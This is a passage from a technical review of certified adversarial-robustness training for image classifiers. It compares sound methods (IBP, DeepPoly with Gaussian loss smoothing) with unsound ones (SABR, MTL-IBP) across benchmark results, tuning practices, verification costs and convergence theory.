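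On MNIST at 0.3 with ω = 1, certified accuracy averaged over four runs was 80.0% with the constant margin, 81.8% with the version that had the fewest jumps, and 57.0% with the one that had the most. At ω = 0.01, the number of jumps made no clear difference. The shape of the loss can therefore outweigh precision, but the experiment does not establish that jumps alone are responsible, because the margin also rises more steeply between jumps as F grows. With ω = 1 and F = 1,000, the widened upper limit changes 1,001 times as fast as the original, which distorts the gradient even where the loss is continuous.

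Attempts to repair the precise relaxations mostly replaced one problem with another. For example, always using the lower line x for unstable units removes CROWN's jump at |l| = u but creates a new one at u = 0. None of the modifications Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed IBP.

Lee and colleagues had more success with a new sound relaxation. It follows CROWN-IBP but uses one gradient step to choose a slope between 0 and 1 for each lower line, tightening the final bound. Any slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the loss remains sound. The step also sets many slopes to zero, which makes the loss smoother. The table gives standard accuracy, then verified accuracy, for a small CIFAR-10 network, calculated from the published error rates.

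| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.02% / 44.61% | 67.52% / 49.85% | 71.20% / 51.50% | 68.51% / 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 53.58% / 37.20% | 54.44% / 35.53% | 59.22% / 38.12% | 57.47% / 38.48% |
| 8/255 | 44.29% / 29.05% | 38.63% / 24.63% | 43.23% / 26.98% | 43.99% / 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 32.90% / 21.74% | 23.35% / 15.58% | 24.89% / 17.93% | 34.07% / 22.13% |

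At 2/255, all three of the more precise relaxations beat IBP, two of them without addressing the optimisation problem. Each method's network was verified with that method's bound, but a better verifier could not put IBP ahead of CAP, because the IBP-trained network withstands attacks on only 50.60% of the images.

The paradox is therefore much weaker at small radii. The main comparison by Jovanović and colleagues used only large ones. In their own results for MNIST at radius 0.1, DeepZ beat IBP on both networks, by 3.0 points on one and an insignificant 0.3 points on the other.

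### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, considered it more promising to adapt the training procedure to existing relaxations than to design better-behaved ones. Gaussian Loss Smoothing, the method of Balauca and colleagues, takes this route. It replaces the loss at the weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

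$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + e)\big]$$

If L does not grow too fast, the average has derivatives of every order, even where L jumps. In the one-weight example with σ = 0.5, the slope of the averaged bound at w = 0.1 is −0.20 instead of +1, so the gradient now points across the jump, towards the higher bound.

The amount of smoothing is a compromise between removing bad local minima and keeping the loss from becoming too flat. In plots of the DeepPoly loss for one CNN3, σ = 10<sup>−6</sup> left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> removed it, and 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> made the loss almost flat. Yet training worked best with larger values, between 10<sup>−3</sup> and 10<sup>−2</sup>, so such plots are a poor guide to choosing σ.

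Nobody can compute the average exactly, and Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. The gradient-free one, called PGPE, draws random changes e<sub>i</sub>, computes the loss at θ + e<sub>i</sub> and θ − e<sub>i</sub>, and adds up the changes, weighted by the difference in loss:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) \;\propto\; \sum_i e_i\,\big[L(\theta + e_i) - L(\theta - e_i)\big]$$

It needs only loss values, so it also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. But 256 evaluations cover only 128 directions, and CNN3 has between 5,000 and 7,000 weights.

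The gradient-based version, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at perturbed weights, and two samples per step are enough. It can smooth out the irregularities between jumps, but it does not reliably remove the jumps, because ordinary gradients do not include their effect. In the one-weight example, its average slope at w = 0.1 is +0.58, which still has the wrong sign.

### Is the averaged loss still sound?

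The relaxation gives a valid upper bound on each perturbed network's worst-case loss, so the average of these bounds is an upper bound on the perturbed networks' average worst-case loss. It is not necessarily an upper bound on the worst-case loss of the unperturbed network, which is the one that is certified at the end.

In the one-weight example at w = 1, the true minimum of the output and CROWN's lower bound are both 1. With σ = 0.5, the averaged lower bound is about 1.027, which exceeds the true minimum and so is not valid. Gaussian Loss Smoothing's training loss is therefore also unsound, strictly speaking. Its error has a different source from those of SABR and MTL-IBP, because every loss it evaluates covers the whole allowed box for the network being evaluated. The error also tends to zero as σ does, wherever the loss is continuous. RGS starts with σ = 10<sup>−3</sup> and multiplies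 it by 0.4 whenever the learning rate drops.

### Accuracy with and without smoothing

The next table gives standard and certified accuracies for CNN3, trained with ordinary gradients or with PGPE.

| Benchmark | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, ordinary | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.02% / 91.23% | 94.52% / 87.02% | 95.95% / 90.04% | 97.44% / 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.02% / 77.23% | 89.16% / 74.00% | 85.70% / 66.69% | 91.05% / 74.28% |
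| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.05% / 37.69% | 44.55% / 34.09% | 47.70% / 36.72% | 54.17% / 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.63% / 25.72% | 30.48% / 21.75% | 33.06% / 22.97% | 31.37% / 22.19% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly has a higher certified accuracy than IBP on all four benchmarks, which reverses the paradox. Part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, since PGPE only adds noise to a loss that was already easy to optimise. DeepPoly with PGPE has a higher certified accuracy than IBP with ordinary gradients at the two small radii, but a lower one at the two large radii. PGPE also started from adversarially trained weights, so smoothing is not the only difference between the PGPE and ordinary-gradient results. RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same schedule as ordinary training. It raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 36.72% to 41.14%.

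RGS requires little enough compute to train a larger network, CNN5. Balauca and colleagues also tuned the unsound methods for this network. They did not report every combination for TinyImageNet.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.94% / 95.82% | 54.92% / 45.36% | 19.55% / 13.92% |
| SABR | 98.81% / 96.28% | 66.73% / 52.11% | – |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74% / 96.25% | 67.03% / 53.81% | 26.92% / 18.07% |
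| DeepPoly, ordinary | 98.50% / 95.95% | 65.43% / 53.16% | – |
| DeepPoly, RGS | 98.97% / 97.15% | 67.88% / 54.91% | 27.84% / 19.73% |

DeepPoly with RGS has the highest standard and certified accuracy in every column. The row above it, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients, matters more for the question of soundness. This sound method beats IBP on CIFAR-10 by 10.5 points of standard accuracy and 7.8 points of certified accuracy, and it comes within 0.7 points of MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. Smoothing adds another 1.75 points, so most of the improvement over IBP comes from the more precise bound.

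IBP is both sound and loose, so comparing it with SABR or MTL-IBP cannot show which property reduces accuracy. DeepPoly is also sound but much tighter, and at small radii most of IBP's disadvantage disappears. The success of unsound losses therefore does not show that soundness itself is harmful. Unsound losses remove part of the IBP penalty, and a more precise sound bound can do the same if training succeeds despite its less regular loss.

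At large radii, DeepPoly with RGS falls behind IBP. On CNN5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reaches 25.25% certified accuracy, against 29.12% for IBP and 29.62% for MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that many more units become unstable at this radius and that certification then needs a stronger constraint than DeepPoly supplies. When they started from IBP-trained weights, the same loss led to 29.25%. This four-point difference suggests that optimisation also remains a problem despite the smoothing.

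### Cost and scale

CNN3 has fewer than 7,000 weights, but training it on CIFAR-10 using PGPE with DeepPoly takes 5.6 GPU-hours per epoch, or 840 for all 150 epochs. PGPE can handle relaxations without gradients, but this has helped only slightly so far. On a network with 1,100 weights, replacing DeepPoly with the more precise α-CROWN raised certified accuracy from 85.00% to 85.15%.

RGS is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 with RGS still takes about 350 GPU-hours. On the same type of GPU, IBP takes one hour and MTL-IBP just over three. DeepPoly itself accounts for most of the slowdown, since RGS only doubles its training time.

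The largest CIFAR-10 network that Balauca and colleagues trained this way was a wider CNN5 with 1.25 million weights. At 2/255, it reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy, compared with 70.60% and 56.36% when trained with MTL-IBP. They considered DeepPoly training infeasible for the usual CNN7, which has about 17 million weights. They list 63.24% certified accuracy for a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP, so the unsound method still does better when each method uses its largest listed network.

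In 2026, De Palma still described IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds during training, because its loss is easier to optimise. He also cited recent work on the greater expressive power of networks trained with more precise relaxations, and on overcoming the optimisation problems that come with these relaxations.

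## Where sound interval training remains competitive

The case for unsound losses rests largely on comparisons with IBP-trained networks, so its strength depends on how well researchers had tuned those networks. When Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, they took the IBP results from earlier work. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP had 66.84% standard and 52.85% certified accuracy, while SABR had 79.24% and 62.84%. Gains this large were a strong argument for giving up soundness.

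At 8/255, the argument for unsound training was weak from the start. SABR's standard accuracy was 52.38%, against 48.94% for IBP, but its certified accuracy was only 0.16 points higher, at 35.13% against 34.97%. Even this small lead came from the verifier, since MN-BaB certified 35.30% for the published IBP network, slightly more than for SABR.

### One implementation for all methods

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues object that papers usually quote the results of older methods, even though the verifier, time limit and training schedule differ. Many published figures are also the best of three training runs. Mao and colleagues implemented six certified training methods in one library, tuned each one, trained with one fixed random seed and certified every network with MN-BaB.

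They also corrected errors in batch normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Some earlier code changed these statistics between the ordinary loss and the robust loss within a single training step. The two losses were then computed on slightly different networks, which prevented training on a mixture of them.

The effects of the corrections and the tuning are hard to separate, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not. For IBP on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The new code gave 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% after tuning, so tuning mattered more in this case.

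The table gives certified accuracies in per cent, first as published and then as measured in *CTBENCH*.

| Benchmark | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 / 98.26 | 97.76 / 98.21 | 98.22 / 98.40 | 98.39 / 98.52 | 98.37 / 98.47 | 98.38 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 / 93.80 | 92.98 / 93.90 | 93.40 / 93.68 | 93.62 / 93.95 | 93.51 / 93.64 | 93.62 / 93.90 |
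| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 / 55.99 | 53.97 / 57.11 | 62.84 / 63.61 | 61.56 / 61.27 | 62.98 / 64.21 | 63.24 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 / 35.28 | 33.38 / 32.59 | 35.13 / 35.34 | 35.10 / 35.25 | 34.65 / 35.11 | 35.44 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 / 19.82 | 17.93 / 22.14 | 20.46 / 20.96 | 20.82 / 21.58 | 22.16 / 22.31 | 26.09 / 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the order of the six methods stays the same, and SABR's lead over IBP shrinks from 10.0 to 7.6 points. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP and CROWN-IBP move from the last two places to ahead of SABR and STAPS. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP moves up to third and is level with SABR, averaging 34.99% over three seeds against SABR's 34.97%. IBP's standard accuracy is still much lower than MTL-IBP's, at 48.51% against 54.28%.

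The networks also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six networks are provably robust on 2,268 of the 10,000 test images, and none is provably robust on another 5,206. If the networks failed independently, the expected numbers would be 18 and 766. The choice among the six methods therefore affects the outcome for only about a quarter of the images.

*CTBENCH* has limits as a ranking. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated standard accuracy as secondary, so CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 fell from the published 71.52% to 67.60%. They also mostly kept the published values of SABR's subselection ratio λ. On TinyImageNet they used λ = 0.4, and SABR ended up behind CROWN-IBP. De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% certified accuracy there with SABR at λ = 0.01, so CROWN-IBP's lead reflects a narrow search over λ.

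### Comparing the whole trade-off

Comparing a single network per method can also mislead. If one method has higher standard accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, the winner depends on which point on its method's trade-off each paper reports. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on its method's Pareto front if no other network of that method is better on one accuracy and at least as good on the other.

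They studied IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the CNN7. For each method and benchmark, they ran three 100-trial searches over 12 to 14 training settings at once. After each trial, a statistical model predicted standard and certified accuracy for untried settings, and the search next tried the settings predicted to extend the front most. The searches left out networks with very low accuracy on either measure; at 2/255, for example, they required at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy.

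Complete verification of every trial would have taken too much computation, so the searches used the fast verifiers IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues then ran αβ-CROWN on the networks along each front, skipping near-duplicates and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The next table gives the standard accuracy, then the certified accuracy, in per cent, at the two ends of each front.

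| Benchmark | End of the front | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Highest standard | 75.26 / 54.29 | 79.49 / 54.13 | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.54 / 62.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Highest certified | 69.18 / 55.99 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest standard | 62.20 / 28.33 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.82 / 32.55 |
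| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest certified | 50.98 / 35.35 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Highest standard | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 39.80 / 30.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Highest certified | 31.92 / 21.82 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, the combined front of all four methods contains only networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. SABR does best at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, though at 2/255 their highest certified accuracies differ by 0.12 points. On TinyImageNet, even with better tuning, the older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, each have a best certified accuracy more than eight points below that of MTL-IBP.

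CROWN-IBP comes much closer on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One network reaches 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy, 8.7 and 3.8 points above the CROWN-IBP network in *CTBENCH*. Tuning may not explain all of this gain, because Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each logit difference. Their best networks at 2/255 relied mainly on the more precise CROWN-IBP bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, the search almost always switched to plain interval bounds by the end of the warm-up. This agrees with the finding that precise sound relaxations help at small radii and lose their advantage at large ones.

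At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP produce the networks with the highest standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP give better trade-offs where certified accuracy is high. The differences are modest. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy exceeds IBP's by 0.39 points. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points when they retrained networks with three seeds, and they treat only larger differences as significant. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP has the highest certified accuracy they list, 94.00%.

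They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. SortNet, a different kind of network with built-in robustness to such perturbations, does better at 8/255. Müller and colleagues list its standard accuracy there as 54.84% and its certified accuracy as 40.39%, but it does not beat SABR at the smaller radii.

The search capped λ and the mixing weight α at 0.5, which may have put SABR and MTL-IBP at a disadvantage. At 8/255, SABR's most certifiable network used λ = 0.5, the highest value allowed, while Müller and colleagues and *CTBENCH* had both used 0.7. A wider range might have raised SABR's certified accuracy.

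The fast verifiers may also have caused the search to miss good networks. On the 8/255 fronts, their rankings closely matched those of αβ-CROWN, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. The search could therefore have passed over networks that only a complete verifier can certify, which unsound losses tend to produce at small radii. SABR and MTL-IBP already lead at small radii, so the comparison would understate their advantage.

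### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as earlier papers commonly did, and call the practice clearly problematic. Choosing the best of 300 trials by test accuracy favours networks that happen to do well on those images.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on validation images for all four methods at 2/255, and did so almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalizes to new images. Some of the drop may be due to training on fewer images rather than selection bias.

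The bias affects absolute accuracies more clearly than rankings, because every method benefited from it. But the methods may not have benefited equally, since the searches for SABR and MTL-IBP covered more settings than the search for IBP. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as those at 8/255, are therefore too small to trust. The gap of more than eight points between IBP and the unsound methods at 2/255 is much harder to attribute to the bias.

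### More weight on the ordinary loss

IBP improved mainly because its training loss changed. Gowal and colleagues typically ended training at κ = 1/2, an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss. Later work, including that of Shi and colleagues, dropped the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues tried values of κ up to 0.3, but their best IBP networks on all five benchmarks used κ = 0, which is the IBP loss alone.

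Kaulen and colleagues allowed κ to range from 0 to 1 and found that it strongly influenced both accuracies of IBP-trained networks on every benchmark. The next table gives the final κ for the IBP networks whose settings they list, calculated from the starting value and the factor by which training reduced it. The last column gives the training radius as a multiple of ε.

| Benchmark | Standard / certified accuracy | Final κ | Training radius |
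|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 75.26% / 54.29% | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.40% / 55.54% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% / 55.99% | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.20% / 28.33% | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.87% / 32.83% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% / 35.35% | 0.46 | 1.47 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.24% / 20.79% | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% / 21.60% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
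| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.92% / 21.82% | 0.87 | 1.03 |

The middle network at each CIFAR-10 radius returns to about the loss weighting that Gowal and colleagues used. On TinyImageNet, even the most certifiable network gives the ordinary loss about seven times the weight of the IBP loss. Its standard accuracy is 5.2 points higher than that of the IBP network in *CTBENCH*, and its certified accuracy is 2.0 points higher. Gains on both measures with a weaker IBP penalty are the sign of over-regularization, although other settings changed too.

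A loss with this much ordinary loss in it may no longer be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Let L<sub>clean</sub> be the loss on the unaltered image and L<sub>worst</sub> the worst-case loss. If the IBP loss exceeds L<sub>clean</sub>, the mixture is at least as large as the worst-case loss only when

$$\kappa \;\le\; \frac{L_{\mathrm{IBP}} - L_{\mathrm{worst}}}{L_{\mathrm{IBP}} - L_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

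In the earlier two-class example, these losses are 0.127 on the unaltered image, 0.474 in the worst case and 1.313 for IBP, so the limit on κ is 0.71. A tighter IBP bound lowers the limit. If the interval in the example kept its centre but had a tightness τ of 0.98, as in small networks trained with IBP at large radii, the IBP loss would be 0.486 and the limit about 0.03. The values of κ at 8/255 are far above 0.03. Training at a larger radius raises the IBP loss and therefore the limit, but two of the three networks at 8/255 were trained at almost exactly ε.

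Kaulen and colleagues do not discuss this, and the inference rests on the formula and a constructed example, not on measured losses. If it is right, "sound method" describes only the bound inside the loss, not the whole objective. The IBP network with the highest standard accuracy at 8/255 was trained on a loss that was 72% ordinary loss, so its place on the front is weak evidence for the value of a sound objective.

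The IBP networks in *CTBENCH* provide better evidence because they were trained with κ = 0. At large radii, their certified accuracy is within a few tenths of a point of that of the unsound methods, though on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 their standard accuracy is several points lower.

### The cost of training and certification

Networks trained on the IBP loss alone are easy to certify. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, *CTBENCH* certified each network with verifiers of increasing precision. IBP bounds alone proved robustness on 54.22% of the images for the IBP-trained network, 12.12% for SABR and 0.62% for MTL-IBP. With CROWN-IBP bounds, the figures were 54.57%, 44.79% and 23.31%. Someone who had only enough compute for these two verifiers would have ranked the training methods in the opposite order from the MN-BaB results.

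Certifying with IBP takes little compute, which also helps during training, because the IBP-certified accuracy of an IBP-trained network is a good guide to its final certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues note that MTL-IBP has no such measure for choosing among versions of the network, so they averaged the network's weights over training instead.

But the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* came from tuning for a powerful verifier. The searches by Kaulen and colleagues rewarded networks that fast verifiers can certify, including CROWN, which is more precise than CROWN-IBP. They summarize each front by its hypervolume, here the area covered by all pairs of accuracies that some network on the front equals or exceeds. The values at the end of the searches were:

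| Benchmark | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.475 | 0.482 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.194 | 0.203 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.112 | 0.114 |

Even with fast verifiers, the unsound methods offer better trade-offs at small radii when tuned for them. IBP does better at 8/255, partly because its Pareto front extends to higher standard accuracy.

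Complete verification is where the costs differ most. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, αβ-CROWN needed the following average times, in seconds per image:

| Benchmark | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 45.7 | 37.4 |

IBP's advantage in certification time is about sixfold to sevenfold at 2/255, but at 8/255 its networks took slightly longer to certify than those of MTL-IBP. In *CTBENCH*, by contrast, certifying the IBP network at 8/255 took about 5 hours and the MTL-IBP network about 16. The high κ values may explain the difference, since a weaker IBP penalty makes networks harder to verify. If so, the IBP networks gained standard accuracy but became slower to certify.

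A shorter time limit reduces verification time for the unsound methods. Complete verification of the whole front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours, about what the IBP front had needed at 1,000 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction. The shorter limit lowered certified accuracies somewhat but left nearly the same networks on the front. On TinyImageNet, preserving the front required a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the hours.

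Kaulen and colleagues therefore call for certified training to produce networks that can be verified with little computation, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. They also worry that fair evaluation takes so much computation that it restricts the field to groups with large computing facilities. Their proposal favours losses that lead to easily verified networks, and unsound losses can also do this.

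Training is faster with IBP. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 3 hours for IBP, 7 for SABR and 10 for MTL-IBP. The attack accounts for most of the extra time, which grows with the number of attack steps. They estimate that MTL-IBP with a single attack step takes about three times as long as ordinary training, while IBP takes twice as long.

### Independence from the attack

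IBP training uses no attack, so a weak attack cannot make it less effective. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi et al., 2022) names independence from attack strength as an advantage of certified defences, since stronger attacks later broke many defences that researchers had tested only empirically.

The final guarantee for SABR and MTL-IBP comes from the verifier, so it does not depend on the training attack. A weak attack could at most produce a worse network, and in practice it often doesn't. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP did best with a single attack step on every benchmark except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps lowered certified accuracy.

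They offer an explanation based on unstable ReLUs. Each one divides the input box into regions where the network behaves differently, which makes the worst input harder to find by following gradients. On MNIST at 0.1, they found about a third as many unstable units in the IBP-trained network as in one trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. Certified training smooths the network in this way, so even a weak attack comes closer to the worst case.

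The attack still adds settings to tune. The SABR and MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2/255 were trained with 4 to 9 attack steps and an attack radius enlarged by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. IBP avoids this tuning, but that advantage does not depend on soundness, because any loss without an attack shares it, including a κ mixture that falls below the worst-case loss.

### Convergence theory

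Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training can reach a perfect result on the training set. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two classes, and train only the hidden layer's weights, starting from random values. For each training example i, let u<sub>i</sub> be the IBP lower bound on the margin of the correct class, so that a positive value proves robustness. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, these bounds change at the rate

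$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_j -\ell'(u_j)\,H_{ij}$$

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss, which is always negative, and H<sub>ij</sub> measures how far a change that improves the bound for example j also improves the bound for example i. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H stays above zero, the loss keeps falling until IBP certifies every training example. Wang and colleagues show that this happens with high probability if the hidden layer is wide enough and the radius small enough. At that point IBP also measures the true robust accuracy on the training set exactly, because both equal 100%.

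The limit on the radius is severe. With d input coordinates, n training examples and a permitted failure probability δ, one of the conditions is

$$\epsilon \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}\,n^3}\right)$$

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected H at the start of training, unrelated to SABR's λ. For the 3,072 pixel values and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the denominator is about 6.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The formula leaves a constant unspecified, but a radius of 2/255 is almost certainly far outside its range. Above the limit, the proof gives no guarantee at any width, which Wang and colleagues take as a possible limitation of IBP training itself. The theory thus applies only at very small radii, whereas IBP training competes best at large ones.

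Adversarial training has comparable theory. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that sufficiently wide networks trained with PGD reach a robust loss close to zero, with attacks close to the true worst case. Those proofs do not apply to IBP, because they follow a concrete perturbed input through training and an IBP bound generally corresponds to no single input. The IBP theorem also does not cover mixtures of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss, which gave IBP its best results in the 2026 comparison.
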